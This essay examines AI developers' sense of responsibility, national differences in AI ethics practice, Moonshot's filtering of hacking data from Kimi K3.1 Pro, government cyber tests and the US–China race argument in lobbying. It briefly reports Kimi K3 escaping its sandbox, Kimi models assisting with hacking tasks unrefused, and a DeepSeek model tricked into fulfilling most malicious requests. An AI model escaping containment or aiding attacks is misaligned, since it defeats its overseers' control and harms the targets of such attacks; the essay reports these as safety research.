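But similar gaps between policy and practice exist outside Silicon Valley. Ali and colleagues use a sociological theory from the 1970s that organisations adopt formal policies to satisfy outsiders while daily work carries on much as before. Their example is a school whose principal introduces a reform but seldom visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it. Deng and colleagues cite legal research that found the same thing in human resources departments after the United States passed anti-discrimination laws. If schools and human resources departments behave this way, we don't need Silicon Valley's beliefs to explain why AI companies do. Those beliefs could still influence which problems a company neglects.

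The low status of ethics work seems more cultural, since engineers in many places admire people who build things more than people who fill in forms. But status can depend on rewards. In Deng and colleagues' review, practitioners whose performance targets included documentation kept working on it even though it was laborious. A company can therefore change some of its engineers' behaviour without first changing what they admire.

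Fear can make employees look more indifferent than they are. Dave started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower if something went wrong, and he saw no protection for himself. Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees cited the widely reported departure of Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist, from Google as evidence of the risks that people from marginalised groups face when they speak up.

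Others resist quietly. An engineer told Widder and Nafus about a client who wanted software to track garment workers, whom she had seen on video working from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team kept giving the project a low priority until the client lost interest. Their managers might not have known that the team was delaying it out of a sense of responsibility.

### The belief that somebody else will build it

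Developers who can't blame anyone else can still argue that refusing to build something would make no difference. *No One to Blame* (2026), which classifies the ways nobody ends up accountable for AI, includes presenting AI as inevitable, too complex to govern or beyond meaningful human control. Brown and colleagues describe Franzke's analysis of 70 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found no real consideration of whether a company should develop a technology at all. But guidelines are public documents and don't show what people say when they decide whether to build something.

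One academic made a milder version of the argument. He had invented a general method for improving machine-learning models, and he told Widder and Nafus that nobody could abuse it in ways they couldn't already abuse any other machine-learning algorithm. He may be right that his method allows no new kinds of abuse, but it might make existing kinds more effective.

The argument that "somebody else will build it" is a reason to expect less benefit from holding back, but some benefit remains. The argument is strongest when a rival is about to release the same thing anyway. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that somebody else will publish an equally dangerous tool within a year. Holding back still has a 10% chance of preventing the harm altogether, and otherwise it gives possible victims some time to prepare. Whether that justifies holding back depends on how bad the harm is and what good the tool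 would do in the meantime.

Open-source projects are useful for studying the influence of culture because many contributors have no launch dates or shareholders. Widder and Nafus cite a 2022 study by Widder and others of open-source software for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and videos of real people. Some people use this software to make pornography of others without their consent. The study found that making a system fairer or more transparent does not solve this problem, because the harm comes from how people use it. It also linked open-source licensing to an ideology that rejects any attempt by developers to control harmful use. An engineer in the later interviews expressed a similar view: "can't control what people do".

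This is probably the best evidence in the interviews that a shared belief, rather than a manager or a deadline, can lead developers to displace responsibility. The belief is partly true, since developers can't recall software that thousands of people have copied, but they do choose what to publish. A developer can evidently believe that somebody else could build a harmful product and still decline to help. Another participant's team had removed parts of its tools that would have made it too easy to turn a face detector, which finds faces in a picture, into a system that identifies the people. He knew that anyone determined enough could still train such a system, but he thought it worth making the job harder.

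### Who agrees to be interviewed

These studies depend on volunteers, who are hard to recruit. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and interviewed 13 of them, then found five more participants through their own contacts. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people for 25 interviews. Many declined because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or company lawyers had advised them not to take part. Four participants refused to be recorded.

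People who agree to be interviewed about ethics or safety probably care more about it than their colleagues do, so the studies may overstate how conscientious practitioners are. Confidentiality agreements could bias the results in the opposite direction, because the employees with the most serious things to report may be under the strictest ones. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

Interviewees also have reasons to slant their accounts. An ethics specialist whose advice a company ignored may blame its leaders, and an engineer who ignored the advice may blame the deadline. Only four of Ali and colleagues' 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. Watching people at work would help check these accounts, but Deng and colleagues found only three studies that used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. Even fewer sources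 could show whether AI developers pass on responsibility more than other engineers do, because researchers in these studies rarely ask anyone else the same questions.

The largest gap in this research is on frontier labs. Deng and colleagues finished collecting studies for their review in August 2025, and they say most of those studies looked at older kinds of machine learning. They list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places researchers still need to study. A few employees publicly explained their reasons when they resigned from frontier labs in 2026, but people who resign in protest are unlikely to be typical of those who stay.

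Findings about long supply chains may not apply well to these labs. Anthropic and OpenAI train, test and sell access to their own models, so an employee has fewer other companies to blame, though large teams can still divide up the work. A lab that serves its own model can also watch how customers use it and withdraw access. A company that releases open weights, such as Moonshot, has little power to do either, so it is closer to the position of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed.

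## What comparisons between countries show

If American culture makes AI developers reluctant to accept responsibility for harm, developers in other countries should be less reluctant. Nobody seems to have tested this properly, which would require asking people in the same kind of job the same questions in several countries, then checking what their companies released. Two studies compare technology workers in China and the United States, others cover a single European country, and several surveys compare members of the public who don't build AI.

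Research on practitioners in Asia is especially scarce. Only nine of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included anyone from Asia, while 62 included people from Britain or elsewhere in Europe. The review puts the share of studies with American participants at about 80% in one place and 38% in another, so the size of the imbalance is uncertain.

### Technology workers in China and the United States

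In *Ethical ambiguity and complexity* (2023), Di Di compared American and Chinese technology workers' views of big data. According to Deng and colleagues' summary, American workers worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality. Chinese workers were more optimistic and described big data and AI as tools for narrowing income gaps between regions. They were also less aware of privacy problems, which Deng and colleagues link to China's wider acceptance of government surveillance, including facial recognition.

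In these results, the Americans were the ones who worried about social harm, which doesn't fit well with the idea that American culture makes developers indifferent to society. The Chinese workers' hopes sound more like the Californian ideology, in which technology solves social problems more or less by itself.

The Chinese workers' optimism, which Deng and colleagues take as a sign of low awareness of responsible AI, may instead reflect a different judgement of the facts. The gap between rich coastal cities and poor inland provinces is a major political issue in China, as race is in the United States, so workers in each country may have thought first of the inequality they knew best. An engineer can know that algorithms are sometimes biased and still expect AI to help poor provinces more than it hurts anyone. Workers in China also have reason to be careful about criticising technology that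 their government uses.

Several other studies in the review found that technically trained people in Asia were enthusiastic about progress and played down responsible AI. The researchers often attributed this to organisations that put innovation ahead of ethics. American ethics specialists made a similar complaint about product teams rushing to meet launch dates.

For *Navigating ethical boundaries*, Di and Nishikawa (2025) interviewed 98 technology workers in the two countries about conflicts between their own principles and their employers' practices. Some workers deferred to the market, some compromised their principles, and some upheld ethical guidelines while also criticising them. Di and Nishikawa describe the same three strategies for both countries, though they found national differences in how people used them.

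Di and Nishikawa call deference to the market "market fundamentalism", the same belief that Metcalf, Moss and boyd thought was hindering ethics work in Silicon Valley. If Chinese workers defer to the market too, the belief is probably not unique to California. It may have spread from there with the industry, or people in any competitive company may come to feel that the market leaves them no choice.

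### Works councils and participatory design

German law has long given employees a say in how companies are run. Sloane and Zakrzewski (2022), in *German AI Start-Ups and “AI Ethics”*, argue that this tradition shaped what AI start-ups in Germany mean by ethics. They interviewed 64 people, nearly two thirds of them founders or co-founders.

Employees at one start-up that made computer-vision software for factories wanted to be able to refuse military customers, so the managers set up an ethics council of an employee, a doctoral candidate and a student. The council asked staff what they considered ethically relevant and turned the answers into a spreadsheet. Staff then scored each potential client or project, and the company compared the average with fixed thresholds. Work with a low score could go ahead. The council discussed cases just above the threshold and senior managers rejected extreme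 ones outright, although the founders still effectively made every decision.

Sloane and Zakrzewski trace this arrangement to *Mitbestimmung*, or co-determination, the participation of employees in company decisions. In 1920, Germany passed its first law on works councils, the elected bodies that represent a company's staff. Since 1976, companies with at least 2,000 employees have had to include employee representatives on their supervisory boards. Workers at AI start-ups are not unionised, and works councils are less common in companies run by their owners. Sloane and Zakrzewski therefore argue that the tradition persists in start-ups as an idea of what is ethical.

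The managers also had an ordinary business reason. One interviewee said the company could not pay talented young people much, so it offered them free beer, cereal and "real participation". A start-up in San Francisco with the same hiring problem might do the same. The Google employees who resigned over Project Maven in 2018 had no works council, so workers don't need a German tradition to object to military contracts. Sloane and Zakrzewski interviewed no American start-ups, and they acknowledge that companies already interested in ethics were more likely to take part.

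When the staff used the spreadsheet to vote on customers, they sorted them into acceptable and unacceptable ones, which is close to the good-guys-bad-guys framing that critics consider American. But they did it because they felt partly responsible for what customers would do with the software, so in this case the framing worked against displaced responsibility, which also complicates the critics' account. It would be less useful against a harm that no customer intended.

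The evidence from Norway is weaker. Deng and colleagues report that Norwegian practitioners stressed fair results and wanted users to have a say in design. Deng and colleagues link this to the country's tradition of participatory design, in which future users help design a system. The finding comes from *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Akbar, Khan and colleagues, 2024), which used a literature review and a questionnaire to rank the obstacles to trustworthy AI, and such a ranking can't show where people's values came from.

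A fitting tradition is also easy to find once the results are known. If the Germans had been the ones who wanted to hear from users, someone could have credited works councils for that too. A more convincing study would first use a country's traditions to predict which practices its developers favour, and then interview them.

### Culture or data-protection law

European AI practitioners may be more attentive to ethics because of their laws. Deng and colleagues found that awareness of responsible AI was consistently higher in studies of European practitioners. Those in Germany, France, Italy, Finland and several other countries often said they had learned about it through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. In Britain and the United States, practitioners more often learned about it from company policies and public discussion. In Australia,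 the government's AI Ethics Principles had a similar effect.

European practitioners were often most familiar with privacy and security, which the GDPR covers. The GDPR explains this better than a more conscientious culture does, because such a culture should make Europeans more aware of every kind of harm. Practitioners in both Italy and Finland also mention the GDPR, although the two countries have quite different cultures.

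American developers seem to respond to law in much the same way. In early studies, many practitioners saw no ethical issues in their work. The main concern they did raise was privacy, because of the GDPR and California's privacy act. Privacy also came first in all four surveys in the review that compared practitioners' priorities. Even if Californian culture made engineers ignore their duties to society, they evidently still noticed a legal duty enforced by fines.

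Culture and law are hard to separate completely. Voters who care about privacy tend to get stricter privacy laws, and works councils are both a German tradition and a legal institution. But a government can copy a law much faster than it can change what engineers believe. A law can also influence companies before it takes effect. Deng and colleagues found that many companies wrote internal policies and hired specialists because they expected regulation.

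These findings all concern what people know and talk about. A German engineer who can explain the GDPR may still work for a company that releases a dangerous model, especially since a law on personal data does little to regulate a model that can break into computers.

### What the public wants from AI

Several researchers have compared public attitudes in different countries. Their participants were not developers, so the results describe only the societies developers live in.

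Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 52 people in Germany and 60 in China for *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*. Each participant rated 15 short descriptions of what AI might do in the next decade, drawn at random from 71, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The German participants were generally more cautious, and the Chinese participants were more optimistic about the benefits to society.

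The researchers then calculated how strongly perceived risk and benefit predicted each person's overall judgement. For the Chinese participants, the two had almost equal weight (0.46 for risk and 0.48 for benefit). For the Germans, benefit had about twice as much weight as risk (0.72 and 0.34). So the Chinese participants, who were more optimistic, also gave relatively more weight to risk. Someone who is optimistic about AI may still reject a particular use that looks dangerous.

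These were small convenience samples from countries with about 1.5 billion people combined. An earlier study by Sindermann and colleagues, cited by Brauner and colleagues, also found that Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than German participants, but it found no such difference in fear of AI.

Brauner and colleagues also describe a much larger 2025 survey of 20 countries, in which attitudes to AI depended mainly on age, sex and education. Men, younger people and the better educated were more positive. In most countries, AI developers are disproportionately young, educated men, so engineers in Hangzhou and San Francisco may have more in common with each other than with their neighbours. In their seven-country experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found that professionals preferred safety less strongly than others did.

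Brauner and colleagues also summarise a study closer to practitioners, in which Dumbach and colleagues (2021) compared healthcare companies adopting AI in Germany and China. The German companies focused more on challenges, while the Chinese companies focused more on development and future research. Brauner and colleagues interpret this difference as public attitudes affecting behaviour. German companies may also have had more challenges to deal with, since strict rules protect patients' data.

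In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked European Americans, African Americans and people in China to imagine their ideal AI. Compared with European Americans, Chinese respondents considered it less important to control AI and more important to feel connected with it. They were also more open to AI that had emotions and acted spontaneously. Ge and colleagues think this is because European American culture treats a person as separate from the world and acting on it, while Chinese culture treats the two as connected.

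The African Americans' answers had something in common with those of both other groups. Their differences from European Americans are useful evidence because both groups live under the same laws and can buy the same products, so neither laws nor products can easily explain those differences. They also show why it is difficult to talk about one American culture. But the respondents were describing a product they would like to have, and nobody has asked whether developers who want AI to be a companion are relaxed about a model that escapes from its sandbox.

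### Safety frameworks in different countries

Companies' published accounts of their safety procedures are closer to the decisions at issue. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) examined how companies and governments were handling open-weight models in mid-2025. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where they work, had assessed developers' safety practices the year before. It found that some companies had robust procedures while others had no structured safety framework, meaning a document that sets out which dangers a company will test for and what it will do about them.

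The gaps appeared at both American and French companies. Meta, an American company, had updated its framework but then released the weights of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment against it, which the framework didn't commit Meta to do. Mistral, a French company, had reportedly agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, but its own published framework covered only the screening of what users type in, with no further testing of what its models could do.

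Governments left companies a lot of freedom at the time. China's 2023 rules on generative AI applied to open-weight models, but focused on content, intellectual property and users' rights rather than tests for unexpected abilities. The United States had no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models, and in January 2025 President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's order setting safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI in general. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company could therefore release a model that another would have considered too dangerous.

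Two American companies can also differ greatly. Meta released its model weights to everyone, while Anthropic later restricted its Mythos model to a few dozen organisations. This difference would be hard to predict from nationality. It doesn't prove that Meta was more reckless, because Meta's models were much less capable than Mythos.

Frameworks are also only promises, and Özcan and colleagues warn that outsiders cannot verify whether a company follows its framework or whether the framework works. Long frameworks from a country's companies may therefore reflect skill at writing such documents rather than greater concern about harm.

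### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the stereotype of the careless Chinese lab

Moonshot's decision to filter Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data in October 2026 is a good test of the stereotype that Chinese labs don't care about safety. According to AsiaOne, the company removed hacking material from the model's training text and from its practice environments for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot kept the material on general coding.

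On Moonshot's hacking test, the filtered model scored 81% and the unfiltered model scored 90.5%, so the filtered model failed twice as many tasks. Constantin reported that the previous model scored 33.3%, which suggests Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a much weaker commitment than promising not to publish a dangerous model. If another company's model can already hack just as well, Moonshot can release its own without breaking the commitment. This resembles the argument that somebody else will build it anyway, and it doesn't account for who has access to the other model.

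In December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on three simulated computer networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had introduced in June. Neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks, and the testers didn't have to modify it or trick it into helping. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) adds that each successful attack cost about $42 and that Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so it can block dangerous requests.

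Moonshot probably kept to its stated aim, since Anthropic already had stronger models than Mythos 5. Moonshot also gave anyone with enough computing power an ability that Anthropic had reserved for approved users. AISI's test can't show how much the filtering helped, because that would require running the unfiltered version on the same networks.

A few months earlier, in July, British and American government testers examined Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the best models at hacking. Forkast (2026) reported that K3 scored 32% on a test using flaws in the software that Google's Chrome browser uses to run web pages' code, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. The testers also found that K3's safeguards failed to block hacking tasks. Moonshot planned to publish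 the model's weights four days later.

Chinese culture didn't change between July and October, so it can't explain why the company took more care with the second model. A more obvious reason is that the second model was more capable. A model that nearly matches its rivals could add much more to what attackers can already do than one that trails far behind.

Moonshot was also under pressure from governments. China published draft export controls on AI hacking tools a week before the announcement, and publishing a model's weights might well count as exporting them. But Moonshot must have filtered the data before or during training, and training takes far longer than a week, so the draft can't have caused the decision unless the company knew or guessed it was coming, as companies sometimes do. The American accusations about Nvidia chips came in July, early enough to have had some influence.

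Moonshot also had commercial reasons to remove the hacking material. Most businesses want a coding model to write software rather than attack it, so Moonshot probably lost few customers by doing this. The company also needed to repair its reputation after Kimi K3 escaped from its sandbox in August. An American company in the same position would have had the same incentives.

Meta, Mistral and Moonshot all publish weights, so comparing them avoids the problem of comparing an open-weight developer with a closed one:

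| Company | Country | Precaution | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | United States | Published a safety framework and updated it | A public assessment of its most advanced open models against the framework |
| Mistral | France | Screened users' inputs and reportedly agreed to the EU code | A published framework for testing what its models can do |
| Moonshot | China | Removed hacking material from training and published the effect | Refusals of hacking tasks in AISI's tests |

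Moonshot does at least as well in this comparison as the two Western companies, Meta and Mistral. The comparison is a little unfair to those two, because the information about them dates from July 2025, when open models were less dangerous and there was less reason to filter them. It also covers only one company from each country. Still, Moonshot deliberately made its model worse at something, which is evidence against the view that Chinese labs are careless by nature. But being no more careless than Meta is a low standard for a company that publishes a model with these abilities.

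### The values in the models' answers

If developers' national values affect their products, those values might appear in how AI models answer moral questions. The Economist tested this by giving 25 frontier models the World Values Survey, a questionnaire that researchers have used since 1981 to compare beliefs in about 100 countries. The survey places respondents on two scales, one from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from concern with survival and basic collective needs to concern with self-expression.

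Most models were in the secular, self-expressive corner, far from the populations of most countries. The Chinese models did not form a group of their own. OpenAI's GPT‑4o, trained in San Francisco, and DeepSeek's R1, trained in Hangzhou, were almost identical. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were also close together. But R1 and a later DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, were at opposite ends of the traditional-to-secular scale.

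The similarities probably come from shared training data. English makes up 46% of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that many developers train on, so a model trained in Hangzhou learns a lot from what Americans have written. The differences probably come from later stages of training, when a company chooses which answers to reward. Anthropic, for instance, draws on the United Nations' declaration of human rights for the principles it trains Claude to follow.

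A lab's country therefore predicted little about its model's answers, and in DeepSeek's case the company predicted little either. The answers are weaker evidence about the developers than they seem, because an engineer with thoroughly Chinese values can train a model that answers like a college-educated American. The questionnaire also covers subjects such as religion and personal freedom, and a secular engineer who values self-expression could hold any view about who is to blame when a model does harm.

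## What companies say about China when they argue against rules

American technology companies often tell lawmakers that safety rules at home would let China win, although AI labs in different countries are more alike than national stereotypes suggest. The companies cast countries as good guys and bad guys, with China as the danger and freedom for American companies as the remedy. Advertisements, testimony and lobbying papers contain many examples, but these are meant to persuade, so they are poor evidence of what anyone at a company believes.

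Much of the history comes from *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article by the journalist Liu. The article draws on *When the chips are down*, a paper Liu wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. Liu accepts that some people who talk about a race sincerely believe in it, while others want contracts, looser rules or returns on their investments.

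Liu also discloses a conflict of interest. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that also supports the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. It funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that Liu thinks influenced American policy on China. It also once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Liu criticises several of these organisations, so the funding doesn't seem to have made Liu lenient toward them. But the foundation works on catastrophic risks, and a publication it funds may be quicker to doubt arguments against safety rules.

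### From China's 2017 plan to OpenAI's requests

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed at once. According to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One official later decided that Altman's claim was just a sales pitch.

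Mark Zuckerberg used China to argue against rules when he testified to the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He said that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square as a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. China was already authoritarian then, so his tone probably changed more because of Facebook's situation than China's.

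Defence companies used the same rivalry to ask for money. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. In January 2025 Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

The best-known use of the argument against a safety law was in 2024, against California's SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm a16z paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but opponents had raised many other objections, so the veto doesn't show that the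 China argument worked. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, later ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would help China "surge ahead".

In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. Just Security lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the many that replied. OpenAI (2025) opened its submission by quoting Trump's order on America's "global dominance" in AI. Liu counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, which brought up China in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, increase the government's use of AI and loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

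All three requests would help OpenAI even if China had no AI industry. If OpenAI had started from a worry about China and worked out its requests from there, they probably wouldn't all have been good for its business too. The government had also just announced that it wanted dominance, and people asking a government for favours tend to borrow its language. The submission is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI thought would persuade the White House than of what its engineers think of China.

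### Entente and *Situational Awareness*

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more ambitious case for staying ahead. Amodei described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a RAND draft. A coalition of allied countries would build up AI quickly while restricting its rivals' access to key chips. Authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits or face a coalition with superior AI-enhanced armed forces.

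Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that AI would be strategically decisive and that the survival of the free world depended on it. To beat China, he proposed spending a trillion dollars on computing and energy infrastructure. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and Liu reports that it now manages over $1.5 billion. These investments are some evidence that he believes his predictions about AI, but little evidence of what he thinks about China, because the fund would profit from a building boom whatever caused it.

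Amodei and Aschenbrenner offer nearly pure examples of this framing, since both divide countries into good and bad and propose to strengthen the good ones. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how a concern in 2021 and 2022 with anyone's misuse of advanced AI became a concern with China in particular, which suggests that the focus on China was not inevitable. Putting democracies ahead does nothing by itself about a model that escapes from its sandbox in a democratic country. Amodei, at least, has called for safety measures at home as well as an entente of democracies.

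### What senators heard

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied how such ideas came up in six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The recordings run to 15 hours and include 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes.

Leach calls one theme "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Rijul Gupta, head of the AI company DeepMedia, warned senators against China's state-driven approach to regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia wanted senators to weigh national security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would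 reinforce the Communist Party's values, and asked how America could promote AI that strengthened democracy and open markets.

The quotations only partly support Leach's conclusion that this way of talking closes off criticism. Gupta also said that "something needs to be done", and Dally accepted that abuse mattered, so neither treated the rivalry as the only concern. The paper's table lists only eight of the 21 witnesses as purely industry representatives, and another three as combining industry with academia or ethics research, although Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Two of the witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

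The paper gives examples of each theme but no counts, so we can't tell how common AI nationalism was. It also can't show that senators learned AI nationalism from companies. Coons, for example, would probably distrust the Chinese Communist Party without any influence from AI companies.

Politicians also use the argument. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, as saying in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that if America fell behind China on AI it would fall behind everywhere. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, even a lobbyist with no opinion about China would mention it, and the race narrative may reflect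 Washington's culture as much as that of AI companies.

### What China's government says it wants

According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the idea that China is racing America to superintelligence, and to lasting dominance through it, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). His claim is only about a race to superintelligence, and he does not deny that the two countries compete.

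Chinese policy documents mostly support him. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Liu. It focuses on spreading AI through existing industries, partly to help the economy cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that benefit a country when they are widely used. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI first would probably require.

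Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, but he thought Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole cared more about efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical machines. Brookings also reports a large gap in spending. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

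Low spending is ambiguous evidence, since China may be aiming for adoption only because it can't get the chips for anything else. David Feith notes in a Hudson Institute analysis that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have called limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their ambitions. But Alvin Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that when America allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing made its companies get approval to buy it. American officials' remarks suggested that none had been sold. A government desperate to reach AGI first would presumably have let its companies buy the chips, though one preparing for a long contest might prefer to build up its own chip industry.

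Statements from late 2026 partly fit the picture of a cautious Chinese government. In September, Gold (2026) wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi Jinping's position. By October, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But Xi can also call for caution without acting on it, and a country that is behind has an obvious reason to want a slower race.

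Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking, which makes it harder to doubt that there is an AI race with China. Chinese companies are evidently competing near the frontier, whatever the state's plans emphasise.

### The case that the rivalry is real

Ordinary AI is already useful for war, spying and repression, so those who take the rivalry seriously don't need to show that Beijing is rushing towards AGI. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviewed 62 academic publications and found many that treated the security concerns as at least partly justified. Some cited the fact that the same AI often has civilian and military uses, and others cited the Chinese army's move towards what it calls "intelligentized warfare". Some critics of the narrative also accepted that people promote it out of genuine belief.

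AEI, an American think tank, reports that John Moolenaar told a hearing of the House committee he chairs that China is desperate for American-designed chips because AI is already changing how countries fight wars and run their governments. The Austrian research institute oiip also thinks the contest between the United States and China is a real race, although most other countries can get AI that is good enough without building frontier models.

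Anthropic published its own version of the case in May 2026, during a visit by Trump to China. According to The Decoder, it described two possible futures. If America closes the loopholes in its chip controls, it gains a lead of 12 to 24 months, and democracies set the norms for AI. If it doesn't, Chinese labs almost catch up and Beijing expands AI-powered surveillance and repression. Anthropic added that a close race would erode safety standards, as Armstrong and colleagues' model also predicts. It noted that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published safety evaluations, and that US government testers had got one DeepSeek model to fulfil 94% of malicious requests with common tricks.

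This argument is legitimate, and Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, also thinks the security risks are real. A person can reasonably want a democracy to have the strongest AI. But published evaluations measure safety only roughly, and Anthropic's figures can't show how Chinese labs would behave if they were ahead.

Talk of a race could also help cause one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens with the statement that America is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. One remark is weak evidence, but the mechanism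 is plausible because American safety advocates face the same difficulty whenever a rival seems to be speeding up.

Graylin prefers to describe the situation as a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. He thinks America is pursuing superintelligence alone while China collects smaller gains from practical uses of AI. The comparison works only if building superintelligence requires both countries. If one country could build it alone, Moolenaar's worry would be more relevant.

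### Whether rules would lose the race

Safety rules wouldn't necessarily help China, even if the rivalry is real. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation achieves it. It would do so only if dropping the rules sped companies up, the resulting lead lasted, and the extra speed made the country safer overall.

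Abiri thinks all these arguments are wrong. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a lead gained by dropping rules would soon disappear. Clear rules can also help companies by reducing uncertainty. Without rules, disinformation and cyberattacks would get worse in the near term, knowledge of biological weapons would spread after that, and companies would eventually deploy AGI that nobody could control. If countries each deregulated for fear of the others, they would all be less safe.

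Abiri's point about the shrinking gap can also support the case against rules, because a country that is barely ahead has less time to spare for safety. If AI soon begins to improve itself rapidly, a lead of a few months might also matter more than it has so far. The evidence on how rules affect speed is weak too, since much of the research concerns environmental regulation. The effect presumably depends on the rule. Publishing a safety policy takes a company almost no time, while a long wait before each release could slow it down a lot.

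In May 2026, Trump was about to sign an order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that he postponed it after calls from the investor David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that.

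Graylin puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months. On that estimate, a 90-day wait could use up the whole lead, so the worry had some basis. But a company can train its next model while the government tests the last one, so a delay in release need not delay research. The scheme was also voluntary, although Sacks reportedly feared that a later government would make it compulsory. By early June the White House had issued an order that allowed up to 30 days (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The argument about China seems to have weakened the rule without stopping it.

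Testing probably matters less to the contest with China than other factors do. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that policy has far less effect than access to capital, research talent and computing power. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. With an advantage that large, American developers could probably spend a month on testing without losing their lead.

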